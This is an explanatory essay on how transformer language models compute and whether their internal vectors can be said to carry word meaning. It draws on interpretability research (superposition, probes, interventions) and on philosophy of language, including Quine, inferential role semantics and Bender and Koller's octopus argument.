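# Meaning and computation inside transformer language models

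## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Almost all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer turns text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers), changes them over many layers of arithmetic, and turns the last of them into a prediction. Researchers often describe some of these vectors as representing what the words mean, and some of the arithmetic as computing with that meaning. It is an open question whether anyone can tell the meaning from the computation inside a network. The answer depends partly on experiments and partly on what one takes meaning to be.

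*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, continues the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person who gives that answer has to know what "capital", "state" and "Dallas" mean, and then work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Even for a person, the line between knowing what the words mean and working out the answer is uncertain. Someone can use the name "Dallas" competently without knowing which state the city is in, so that fact seems to be knowledge about the city rather than part of the name's meaning. But a person hardly understands the word "capital" without knowing that a capital is a seat of government. Theories of linguistic meaning disagree about how much of what follows from a word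 belongs to its meaning.

The model has no visible internal border, since every layer applies the same kinds of operation to every word. Lindsey and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model memorized the ending from a similar sentence in its training text. In that case, it would produce "Austin" without any step that involves Texas.

### How a transformer gets from text to a prediction

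The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called an embedding, and the model looks these up. From then on it keeps one vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of one layer as two additions. If x is the vector at some position when the layer begins, then

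x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer.

The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and it is the only part that moves information between positions. Each head computes a weight for the current position and for every earlier one. It first multiplies the current vector by one matrix to get a "query", multiplies the vector at each of these positions by another to get a "key", and measures how well the query matches each key. It then turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one. Finally, it multiplies each vector by two more matrices, adds up the results in proportion to the weights, and adds the sum to the current vector. For example, if a head at the word "is" puts a weight of 0.8 on "Dallas", it mainly adds a transformed copy of the vector at "Dallas" to the vector at "is".

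The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part handles each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each with one fixed input vector and one fixed output vector. A neuron takes the dot product of its input vector with the residual stream, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Early transformers commonly used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The neuron then scales its output vector by the resulting number and adds it to the stream. One can therefore think of a neuron as detecting a pattern in the stream and adding a fixed vector in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. The architecture does not enforce a division of labour between attention and MLP layers, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026),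 a survey of research on the internals of these networks, attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the only candidates were "Austin" with a score of 5, "Dallas" with 3 and "Sacramento" with 2, their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

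Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the original embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP layer. The unembedding is linear, so the score for "Austin" splits into the same parts, and a researcher can compute each component's direct contribution. (This sets aside layer normalization, a rescaling step that researchers usually treat as a constant for a given input.) A component may also contribute indirectly, by writing something that later layers use, and the component's part of the sum does not include that effect. To describe the indirect routes as well, researchers draw a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour.

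The other property is the split between weights and activations. The weights are the entries of all those matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular text, so they vary with the text. The Dallas prompt doesn't state that Austin is the capital of Texas, so if the model has that fact, it is in the weights. The fact that this prompt concerns Texas, which it never names, can only show up in the activations. Researchers looking for a meaning "inside" a model nearly always look at activations, but they also need the weights to find the steps that lead to an answer.

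### Features as directions

Researchers have turned from single neurons to directions in the space of activations when looking for concepts, because they have often found neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things, which they call polysemantic. A direction is a vector of fixed proportions, such as "two parts of the first number, minus one part of the second", and an activation can contain more or less of it. A feature is a direction that a researcher takes to stand for one concept or property. Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that people in machine learning use "feature" sometimes for the thing in the network and sometimes for what that thing is about. Keeping "feature" for the direction and "concept" for the content helps avoid this ambiguity.

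This practice relies on the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present, and that the dot product of the activation with a direction approximates the strength of that concept. If the hypothesis always held, reading a model would only require finding the right directions.

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. The proposed way out is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to do by hand, with three features in two dimensions. Let the concepts be Texas, French and cooking,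 and place their directions at angles of 120 degrees:

- Texas: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cooking: (−0.5, −0.87)

A text that concerns Texas alone, with strength 2, gives the activation (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference, caused by the overlap between directions, and a ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. If Texas and French are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the right two concepts remain, but at half their strength. If all three concepts are present with strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so no method could distinguish this text from one about none of them.

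The scheme works to the extent that concepts seldom occur together, and how well it works also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues store two features in a single number by subtracting the second from the first. If each feature is present independently one time in a hundred, a decoder with a ReLU recovers about 99 per cent of the variance of each, while the best linear decoder recovers 50 per cent however rare the features are. A poor result from a linear method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

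Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where the features formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. They wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and that caution still applies. Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, not an established fact. The main evidence for it is polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, but these can arise without superposition. For example, if two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap.

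Recent results are also more favorable to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild an activation from a few directions out of a large dictionary. Neurons might be special because the nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts on each one separately, so the neuron axes make a difference to the computation. No operation in the residual stream singles out any axis, so the case for looking at arbitrary directions is stronger there.

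Another objection is that a sum of concept vectors doesn't preserve their order. Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that adding up the concepts 2, 1 and 7 gives the same vector as adding up 2, 7 and 1. This is a serious problem for language, because "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same concepts. They instead multiply a vector for each item (actor) by a vector for its role (subject), then add the results. For sentences of exactly this form, these vectors accounted for over 60 per cent of the variance in the activations of three language models, and over 90 per cent in existing models trained specifically to produce sentence vectors. So even a complete list of the concepts in an activation may leave out part of what the sentence means.

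### Two senses of "inference" and several of "representation"

Engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model rather than training it. Philosophers and logicians use it to mean drawing a conclusion from what is given, as Lindsey and colleagues do when they describe the first step of the Dallas problem as "inferring that the state containing Dallas is Texas". A model that had memorized the sentence about Dallas would still perform inference in the engineers' sense each time it ran, but without drawing any conclusion. One run of the network from input tokens to a prediction is better called a forward pass, so that "inference" can be kept for drawing conclusions and whether a given forward pass contains one can be treated as an empirical question.

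"Representation" causes more trouble because its competing senses are more alike. In machine learning, the word can mean any activation. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, say they use "representations" and "activations" interchangeably. In that sense, a language model trivially represents things, so we can't conclude anything about meaning from the fact that it does.

In *Use and usability*, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly strict levels of representation. At the lowest level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, which requires only a statistical dependence that is not spurious. Heart rate represents excitement in this sense. The middle level requires information that is useful for some goal of the system and in a format the system could use. The signals leaving the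 retina contain enough information to identify an object, but they fail the usual standard for format because extracting that information takes a great deal of further processing. A rat's brain might hold an easily readable record of the texture of a maze's walls, but the record fails the usefulness requirement if the rat only needs to find the exit. The highest level requires that the system actually use the state, so that the state affects what happens downstream.

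Baker and colleagues think that the levels serve different research and that the higher ones are not more correct. A scientist who wants to know what a brain area could contribute may not need the third level. Problems arise when researchers use evidence for one level to support a claim at another. In an informal poll the group held at a 2024 conference, some researchers reported thinking about representations at a higher level than the one they published on, and nobody reported the reverse.

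Yetman's criterion for representation is near the top of this scale. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman considers these four conditions jointly sufficient but leaves open whether each is necessary. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto. Someone who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk is not exploiting its information about streets. The map also carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but it does not represent that ink, because the user does nothing that depends on it. The behaviour does not have to succeed. Someone who holds the map upside down gets lost, but in a systematic way, so the map still represents the streets.

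Even so, knowing that a model uses a state does not settle what the state represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the frog's visual system that respond to small dark moving spots and trigger a snap of the tongue. Biologists have known about these cells for decades but still dispute whether they represent food or small moving objects. Similarly, in the Dallas prompt, an activation that appears while the model is producing "Austin" might represent Texas, but it might equally represent something narrower, such as an instruction to say "Austin" soon. The two would behave alike on this one prompt.

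### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. To find out whether the activation at the end of the Dallas prompt carries the name of a state, a researcher would collect activations from many prompts about different cities, label each with the correct state, and fit a matrix W and a vector b so that Wh + b, where h is the activation, gives the highest score to the right label. The researcher would then test the probe on cities left out of the fitting. Researchers usually keep the probe linear because a more powerful one might compute the property itself from other information in the activation. A successful linear probe is evidence that the activation contains the information in a usable format, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes reliably recovered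 linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task.

An intervention fills that gap by changing an activation during a forward pass and letting the rest of the computation run. The researcher can remove a feature, add more of it, or swap one concept's activation for another's. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an exact method for swapping. The researcher takes a direction for Texas and one for California, computes how much of each the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. An activation with 3 units of Texas and 0.5 of California comes out with 0.5 and 3. A swap is more informative than a removal because it yields a specific prediction. Damage to almost any part of a network can spoil an answer, but only a change of the right content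 should turn a correct answer about one state into a correct answer about another. Lindsey and colleagues obtained that result on the Dallas prompt, using a somewhat different swapping method.

Interventions are also limited, because a direction that changes the output when researchers alter it may capture only part of a concept, or the model may also represent the concept elsewhere. Barez and colleagues note that although researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, other structures that affect refusal may remain undiscovered.

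### Three questions for every case

These distinctions come down to three questions that one can put to any claim that a model represents a meaning.

One of the three questions is whether the content can be read from the model's internal state. The usual test is a probe, and a positive answer is the easiest of the three to get. A negative answer also deserves some suspicion if the probe was linear, as the small examples of superposition show.

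Does the model use this content? Answering that takes an intervention, or another method that separates causes from correlates equally well. The first two questions are surprisingly independent. A probe can find content that has no effect on the output, and an intervention can show that a state matters without revealing what the state represents, as with the frog. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and they likewise warn that meeting one level does not imply meeting the one before.

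Can other computations use the same content unchanged? Baker and colleagues treat something close to this reuse as one form of usability. Many different processes can use a state that means "there is a cat", whether the cat was seen from the side or only heard, and those processes can be simpler because the state leaves out irrelevant detail. In an example Anthropic gives from its own models, once "France" is active in a certain set of Claude's internal vectors, the model can produce the country's capital, currency or continent.

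The third question bears most directly on whether meaning and computation are separate things in a model. Suppose the activation on the way to "Austin" only makes the model more likely to say "Austin". Then putting it into a prompt about the largest city in the state should push the model towards "Austin" there as well. In that case the activation is a step in a calculation, and calling it a representation of Texas adds nothing. If it stands for Texas, the same vector should lead to "Houston" in the new prompt. It then makes sense to distinguish the content from the operations the model performs on it, because the content stays fixed while the operations vary.

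The word "unchanged" sets a strict requirement. If a researcher has to fit a new direction for Texas every time the question changes, they have found several states, each tied to its own computation, and these states may share only the label "Texas."

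## Theories of meaning that include inference and theories that leave it out

If we call one vector the meaning of "Texas" and the later steps a computation with that meaning, we assume that a word can have its meaning apart from the conclusions people draw with it. Philosophers of language disagree about this. Truth-conditional and referential theories first explain what words and sentences mean, and treat inference as something people then do with those meanings. Inferential role theories hold that a word gets its meaning from its place in a pattern of inferences.

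### Meaning first, inference afterwards

On a truth-conditional theory, to know what a sentence means is to know what would have to be the case for it to be true. Donald Davidson proposed in 1967 that a theory of meaning for a language should entail a statement like this one for each of its sentences:

"Dallas is in Texas" is true in English if and only if Dallas is in Texas.

The theory has to derive this from smaller parts, so it isn't empty, even though the same language appears on both sides. "Dallas" refers to a certain city, "Texas" refers to a certain state, and "is in" applies to two things when one lies inside the other. The theory then uses these truth conditions to explain inference, though they don't include the inference themselves. "Dallas is in the United States" follows from "Dallas is in Texas" and "Texas is in the United States" because the premises can't both be true while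 the conclusion is false.

The theory explains less about single words, for which it gives statements such as "'man' applies to x if and only if x is a man." Hilary Putnam and Michael Dummett complained that such statements are uninformative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning*. Anyone who understands this one already knows what "man" means.

Putnam and Saul Kripke gave an influential account of how words get their referents. Someone names a thing, other people pick up the name and intend to use it for the same thing, and a chain of such uses leads to the present speaker, who may have few or false beliefs about it. Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment extends the point to words like "water". Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on the two planets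 would have drawn the same conclusions from sentences about "water" but referred to different liquids. Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that reference depends on things outside the speaker's head.

Theories that leave inference out define meaning separately from it, but whether a given model keeps the two separate is an open question. The test is whether different computations can use the same state for Texas unchanged. Even if they can, we could not tell from the model's activations that the state stands for the Texas on Earth, because a duplicate model trained on identical text from Twin Earth would have the same activations but refer to a different place.

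### Meaning as a role in inference

Wilfrid Sellars, Gilbert Harman, Ned Block and Robert Brandom all developed versions of the opposing view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, the view is roughly that understanding an expression is being prepared to make certain inferential transitions. The word "and" is a good case for this view, because someone who is ready to infer "p and q" from p and q, and either part from "p and q", seems to know everything about what "and" means. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds that nobody can define the physics terms "force", "mass" and "momentum" without using other words from the same group, and that students learn them together by solving problems.

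People draw conclusions from sentences, not single words, so a word's role has to be built from the roles of sentences. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, assigns each sentence a pair of sets, one of the inferences that lead to it and one of the inferences that lead from it. A word's role is the set of these pairs for all the sentences that contain the word. The role of "Dallas" might include the step from "Kim lives in Dallas" to "Kim lives in a city", among many others.

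If an inferential role theory is right, a vector for Texas gets its meaning only from the computational steps that use it. Suppose replacing it with the vector for California changes a model's answers about the capital, the largest city and the governor all at once. An inferential role theorist would conclude that the Texas vector has the role of "Texas". A referential theorist would conclude that several operations use the same content. Both expect the same result, so even this fairly demanding experiment can't show which of them is right.

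*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) proposes a purely behavioural test. A model respects a logical rule if, whenever y follows from x by that rule, the model gives y a probability of at least 1 − δ after x, where δ is small, and still does so when x is reworded in ways that preserve its logic. Højer takes such regularities to reflect the training data and not reasoning. The test measures only outputs, so a model that had memorized every pair would pass.

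Brandom's version is harder to test because it defines a word's role by what speakers ought to conclude, whatever they actually conclude. Block's article explains why someone might want this. If a role includes every inference a speaker is disposed to draw, it includes the speaker's mistakes. An experiment can show that a model goes from "Dallas" to "Oklahoma", but to show that it shouldn't, one has to look at the practices of the people who speak the language. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism? (2024)* suggests that models that also process images could fit a strong form of the theory, in which an expression's role includes the situations where it applies.

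### Two factors and two competences

Twin Earth is a problem for theories that confine inferential roles to the head, since "water" has the same role on both planets. Harman extends the roles into the world to include dealings with the liquid itself. Two-factor theories instead combine an inferential role inside the head with a referent outside it. On these theories, "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" differ only in their inferential roles, while "water" differs between the two planets only in its referent.

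Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nothing ensures that the two factors match. They asked why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they call them two factors of meaning. That seems fair, but it leaves the question unanswered. The question matters for research on models because experiments on a network can only reveal the internal factor. When a researcher labels a vector "Texas", the external factor comes from the researcher's own knowledge of what the words in the prompts refer to.

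Diego Marconi drew a similar distinction between two abilities of speakers. Inferential competence covers relations among words, such as knowing that manatees are mammals. Referential competence is the ability to apply words to things, such as recognizing a manatee. A zoologist who knows manatees from books may have more inferential competence, but less referential competence, than someone who has lived among them. Some patients have lost one ability and kept the other. *Inferential and referential lexical semantic competence* reviews the evidence and finds it consistent with two partly separate systems in the brain. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems (2023)* applies the distinction to models trained only on text. Such models can know something of what "aardvark" means, as can a person who couldn't point one out.

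The relation between the two competences can be tested in a model that also takes images. If swapping a "manatee" vector changed both the conclusions the model draws from a sentence and the name it gives to a photograph, the competences would share a state. If the swap changed only the conclusions, the model might resemble the patients. Neither result would separate meaning from inference in general, because Marconi counts inferential competence as part of knowing what a word means.

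### Is "Dallas is in Texas" part of what "Dallas" means?

Most people would probably call this a fact about the city, since people can use its name without knowing which state it is in, and the city could keep its name if Texas split in two. By contrast, "No bachelor is married" seems true because of what the words mean. Philosophers call such truths analytic, and they call a truth synthetic if it also depends on how the world is.

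Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that nobody had explained the difference between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic statements, whose truth also depends on facts. "No unmarried man is married" is easy to account for, because it remains true however one reinterprets "man" and "married". "No bachelor is married" becomes that logical truth if one replaces "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", so explaining why it is analytic requires explaining synonymy. Dictionary definitions don't help much, since the writer of a dictionary only records that people already treat two expressions as synonymous.

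Another suggestion is that synonyms can replace each other in any true sentence without making it false. But if exactly the same animals have hearts and kidneys, "creature with a heart" can replace "creature with a kidney" in ordinary descriptive sentences, although the two differ in meaning. The replacement can fail in sentences containing "necessarily", because it isn't necessary that whatever has a heart has a kidney. But "necessarily", in the sense needed here, means little more than "it is analytic that", so the explanation is circular.

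Explaining the analytic/synthetic distinction in a circle doesn't prove that the distinction is unreal. Inferential role theorists in particular shouldn't worry about this, since they hold that "force" and "mass" can also only be explained together. Quine's more troubling argument is about how people revise their beliefs. He held that experience tests sentences together, as parts of a whole theory, so people could give up any sentence if doing so improved the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* illustrates this with a hypothetical in which Newton introduced "force equals mass times acceleration" as a definition. Physicists would still accept or reject it according to how plausible they found the surrounding theory.

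The same is true of the word "capital". Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands, but the government sits in The Hague, so "a capital is the seat of government" is not always true, even though it looks like a definition. Someone who learns this may have corrected a belief about capitals or acquired a slightly different meaning for the word, and it is hard to say which. The case of Dallas is also less clear than it seemed, because there are towns called Dallas in Oregon and Georgia too. For someone who needs to keep them apart, "the one in Texas" identifies which town the name refers to, which is much of what one would expect a meaning to do.

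One reply separates definitions from facts by how people learn words. Anyone who learns "bachelor" learns that bachelors are unmarried, but many people use "water" competently without knowing that it is H2O. By this standard, "Dallas is in Texas" is a fact rather than part of what "Dallas" means. Pre-training applies the same prediction objective to definitions and facts, so language models don't learn definitions separately. But a researcher could check saved copies of a model from different stages of training to see whether it ever uses "bachelor" competently before it connects the word with being unmarried.

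Interventions could provide evidence too. Suppose that removing the link from "Dallas" to Texas left the model's other uses of the name intact, while removing the link to "city" disrupted nearly all of them. The model's use of the name would then depend more on the link to "city". Quine can accept this, since he also holds that some beliefs are more central than others. His position would be less attractive if the model depended heavily on many connections and very little on many others, with almost none in between. Even that wouldn't show that the connections it depends on heavily are true by virtue of meaning.

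### Holism and the replies to it

If no principle separates the inferences that constitute a word's meaning from the rest, an inferential role theory seems forced to include them all. This is holism, and Fodor and Lepore consider it a reason to reject such theories. Suppose Ann believes that Dallas is in Texas and Bob believes that it is in Oklahoma. They draw different conclusions from many sentences about Dallas, so on this view they mean different things by the name, and Bob isn't denying what Ann asserts. Bob also can't change his mind, because the sentence he comes to accept will have a different meaning from the one he used to reject.

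Fodor and Lepore also argue that holism conflicts with compositionality, the principle that the meanings of the parts determine the meaning of the whole. People infer "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake", but they might not infer it from "This is rattling" or "This is a snake". So the phrase's inferential role seems to contain something that the roles of its words lack. Block answers that a word's role already covers every sentence in which the word occurs, including those about rattling snakes, so the principle holds trivially. He concedes that this doesn't explain how anyone puts together the meaning of a new sentence. A language model has to do that on most forward passes with finitely many weights, so it can't look up the answer in an infinite set of inferences.

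Readmitting analytic truths would help only to a limited extent. Block points out that "Cats are animals" and "Cats are grown-up kittens" have exact counterparts for dogs and puppies, so analytic inferences alone can't distinguish "cat" from "dog". They can't distinguish "Dallas" from "Houston" either, because whatever is analytic about being a city holds for both, and only facts or a referent distinguish them.

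In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Block describes a middle position called molecularism, on which a word's meaning depends on only a small part of the web. For example, someone might take "chase" to mean "try to catch". Holists can instead replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, or adopt a two-factor theory, on which Ann and Bob at least disagree about the same city. They can also accept that there is no real difference between changing one's beliefs and changing one's meanings.

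Molecularism needs a way to choose which inferences constitute a word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* notes that this seems to require a version of the analytic/synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. Block's 1997 article offers an alternative, which it credits to Paul Horwich, that the inferences that constitute meaning are the ones that explain the rest of a word's use, and they needn't be analytic. Research on models could then investigate which inferences meet this criterion. If a model answered most questions about Dallas by first inferring that Dallas is in Texas, that step would explain much of how it uses the name. "Dallas is in Texas" would then be part of the meaning of "Dallas" in that model, though we wouldn't ordinarily think so. One could take this as a discovery about the model or as a sign that the criterion is wrong.

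Even a strict holist can distinguish a word's role, which stays fixed as long as the weights do, from the conclusion a model reaches on a particular prompt. Holism only rules out dividing the connections stored in the weights into those that make up a word's meaning and those that record facts.

### Whether text alone can supply meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to convey about something outside language. Expressions also have a standing meaning, which is constant across all contexts and must have an interpretation, such as a way of testing it for truth against a model of the world. Text provides only the expressions, so they conclude that no amount of it is enough to learn meaning.

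In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers, learns to predict their messages, and then replaces one of them. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't connect the words to any objects. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar request.

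Current chatbots give sensible answers to such requests. That weakens the illustration but doesn't refute the argument, because developers no longer train these models on text prediction alone, and Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from more than form. They even allow that if a learner can interpret the tests included with program code, which specify the correct output for a given input, those tests could partly ground the code's meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models (2024)* discusses a related proposal, that fine-tuning on human feedback gives a model a standard of evaluation from outside language.

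Bender and Koller define meaning by its relation to something outside the network, so no activation could prove them wrong. They say that a neural representation is neither a standing meaning nor an intent. A finding about activations could still count against a model on their terms, though. They hold that standing meaning is independent of the task, so a model that needed a new state for "Texas" with every new kind of question would fail regardless of how those states related to the world.

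In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" has no object one could point to, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. A postage stamp could be a barcode, a piece of glass or, among intelligent ants, a pheromone. Any of these would be a stamp if someone paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, so on their account the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means.

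They also conclude that neither the training data nor the architecture can settle whether a model has meanings, and that one must examine how its internal states relate to each other. Much of their evidence concerns geometry. Models trained on text recover key relations between colours, and researchers have aligned the word vectors of different languages without telling the program which words correspond. This evidence is weaker than the theory requires, because two vectors can be close together without either leading the model to the other. As they say, a symbol means AND only if it combines with symbols like TRUE and FALSE in the appropriate way. Intervening on a model's states tests that more directly than measuring distances between them. If the theory is right, a complete account of how a model's states affect one another would include most of its meanings, and there would be no separate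 layer of meaning to find.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but argue that text can supply it. Suppose all that Luke has ever read about the mathematician Peano is the false sentence that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel proved this. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Ants that happened to trace the same words in the sand would refer to nobody. Luke refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, and the text that models learn from has that history too.

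Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the linguistic community. Membership might require drawing the usual inferences, which they expect to be relatively easy for a model, or an implicit intention to use words as the community does, which is much harder to establish. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* also warns against making the conditions trivial. Findings about a model's internals could bear on whether it has this intention, for example if a state tracked how other people use a name and the model adjusted its own usage to match, but they could not bear on which city "Dallas" refers to. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model that qualifies could place Dallas in Oklahoma and still be talking about Dallas.

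### Word meaning and context in the transformer

Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, assumes that transformers interpret sentences and asks what theory of meaning their design amounts to. Grindrod treats a token's embedding, which is the same in every text, as its standing meaning, and the vector that attention computes from it as its meaning in a particular context.

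Semantic minimalists and radical contextualists have long disagreed about sentences like "The Netherlands is flat", which is true in a geography lesson but false by the standard of a snooker table. Minimalists hold that such a sentence has a literal content that doesn't depend on the speaker's intentions. Contextualists reply that word meanings aren't the right kind of thing to be part of what someone says until context has shaped them. Grindrod finds elements of both views in the transformer. The embedding and the later vector have the same format, as minimalists would expect, but attention almost inevitably changes the embedding, so the word's standing meaning almost never survives intact.

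The shared format is weak evidence, since every vector in the residual stream has the same number of dimensions, including the final one, which is used to compute scores for the next token. The contents of the embeddings are more informative. In BERT, an early transformer from Google, the nearest neighbours of "horse" are "horses", with a similarity of 0.68, and "dog", with 0.43. Those of "rock" include "stone" (0.46) and "punk" (0.34), so a single vector represents two unrelated meanings.

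Grindrod's account suggests an unusually definite test of whether "in Texas" is part of the standing meaning of "Dallas". If a probe could read a city's state from the input embedding of its name, it would be. If the probe succeeded only after several layers, the model would be adding the information later. But "bike" is also among the nearest neighbours of "horse", and nobody would say bicycles are part of what "horse" means, so the contents of an embedding can't simply be equated with a word's meaning. Grindrod also sets aside the MLP layers, which often retrieve facts. Their output is added to the same sum as the output of attention, and interpretation and knowledge about the city can't be separated in that sum.

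## Meaning measured by what a model expects to come next

We can avoid the problem of dividing up the residual stream by looking only at the model's predictions. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager et al., 2023) proposes that the meaning of a text, for a given model, is the probability the model assigns to each possible continuation. Two texts have the same meaning for the model if it assigns the same probabilities to continuations of both. This resembles an inferential role theory, except that a continuation needn't be a conclusion. "Kim lives in Dallas" can be followed by "So she lives in Texas", but also by "Her brother lives in Oslo".

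### Comparing texts by their continuations

The probability of a continuation shrinks with every token, so Liu and colleagues score it by a kind of average per token. If a continuation t of the text s has m tokens, its score is

M(t | s) = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₘ)^(1/m)

where each P is the probability the model gives to that token after s and the tokens before it. Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.08, for example, get a score of √0.04 = 0.2. The meaning of s is the function that assigns every possible continuation its score.

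Nobody can list all the continuations, so Liu and colleagues take samples. To compare two texts, they let the model write 20 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. They score all 40 after the first text and again after the second, and average the absolute differences between the logarithms of the scores. Here is a small example with three continuations and invented scores:

| Continuation | After "Kim lives in Dallas." | After "Kim lives in Texas." | Difference in logarithms |
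|---|---|---|---|
| She pays no state income tax. | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| She takes the light rail to work. | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| Her nearest neighbour is a mile away. | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.69 |

The distance between the two sentences is (0 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3, or about 0.69. A close paraphrase should have a distance near zero.

Entailment needs a separate test because, unlike distance, it isn't symmetric. Whatever follows from "Kim lives in Texas" also follows from "Kim lives in Dallas", since Dallas is in Texas, but not the other way round. If people only continued a text with its consequences, every continuation of the Texas sentence would also be a continuation of the Dallas sentence. Liu and colleagues therefore check which set of continuations comes closer to containing the other. They take the lower of the two scores for each continuation (0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 in the example) and measure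 how far these minima are from each sentence's own scores. The distance is smaller for Texas (0.23) than for Dallas (0.46), which correctly indicates that the Dallas sentence entails the Texas one.

The gap between those two distances always equals the average of the last column, so the test measures which sentence makes the pooled continuations more probable. A more detailed sentence may do that simply because it gives the model more information. With the model LLaMA-13B, the test found the right direction for about 64 per cent of pairs that people had labelled as entailments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Every pair contained an entailment, so the result doesn't show that the test can distinguish pairs with an entailment from pairs without one.

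The method did better on similarity. Liu and colleagues tested it with the model Falcon-7B on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and its distances had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with the ratings. Using only the probabilities of the next token gave 0.22, presumably because a token like "The" is likely after almost any sentence. A model that other researchers trained specifically to compare sentences reached 0.76.

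However, some details count against equating meaning with continuations. "The dog ate the bone" means the same with or without a full stop, but the model expects a capital letter only after the full stop. Adding missing full stops raised Falcon-7B's correlation with people's similarity judgments from 0.60 to 0.66. Adding the words "This sentence implies" to each sentence raised LLaMA-13B's from 0.65 to 0.78. Those words turn the continuations into conclusions, so people's judgments may follow inferential role more closely than continuations in general. Liu and colleagues also tried a model that accepts images. It tends to describe an image but to carry on from a caption, so they accept that, by their definition, an image and its caption differ in meaning for this model.

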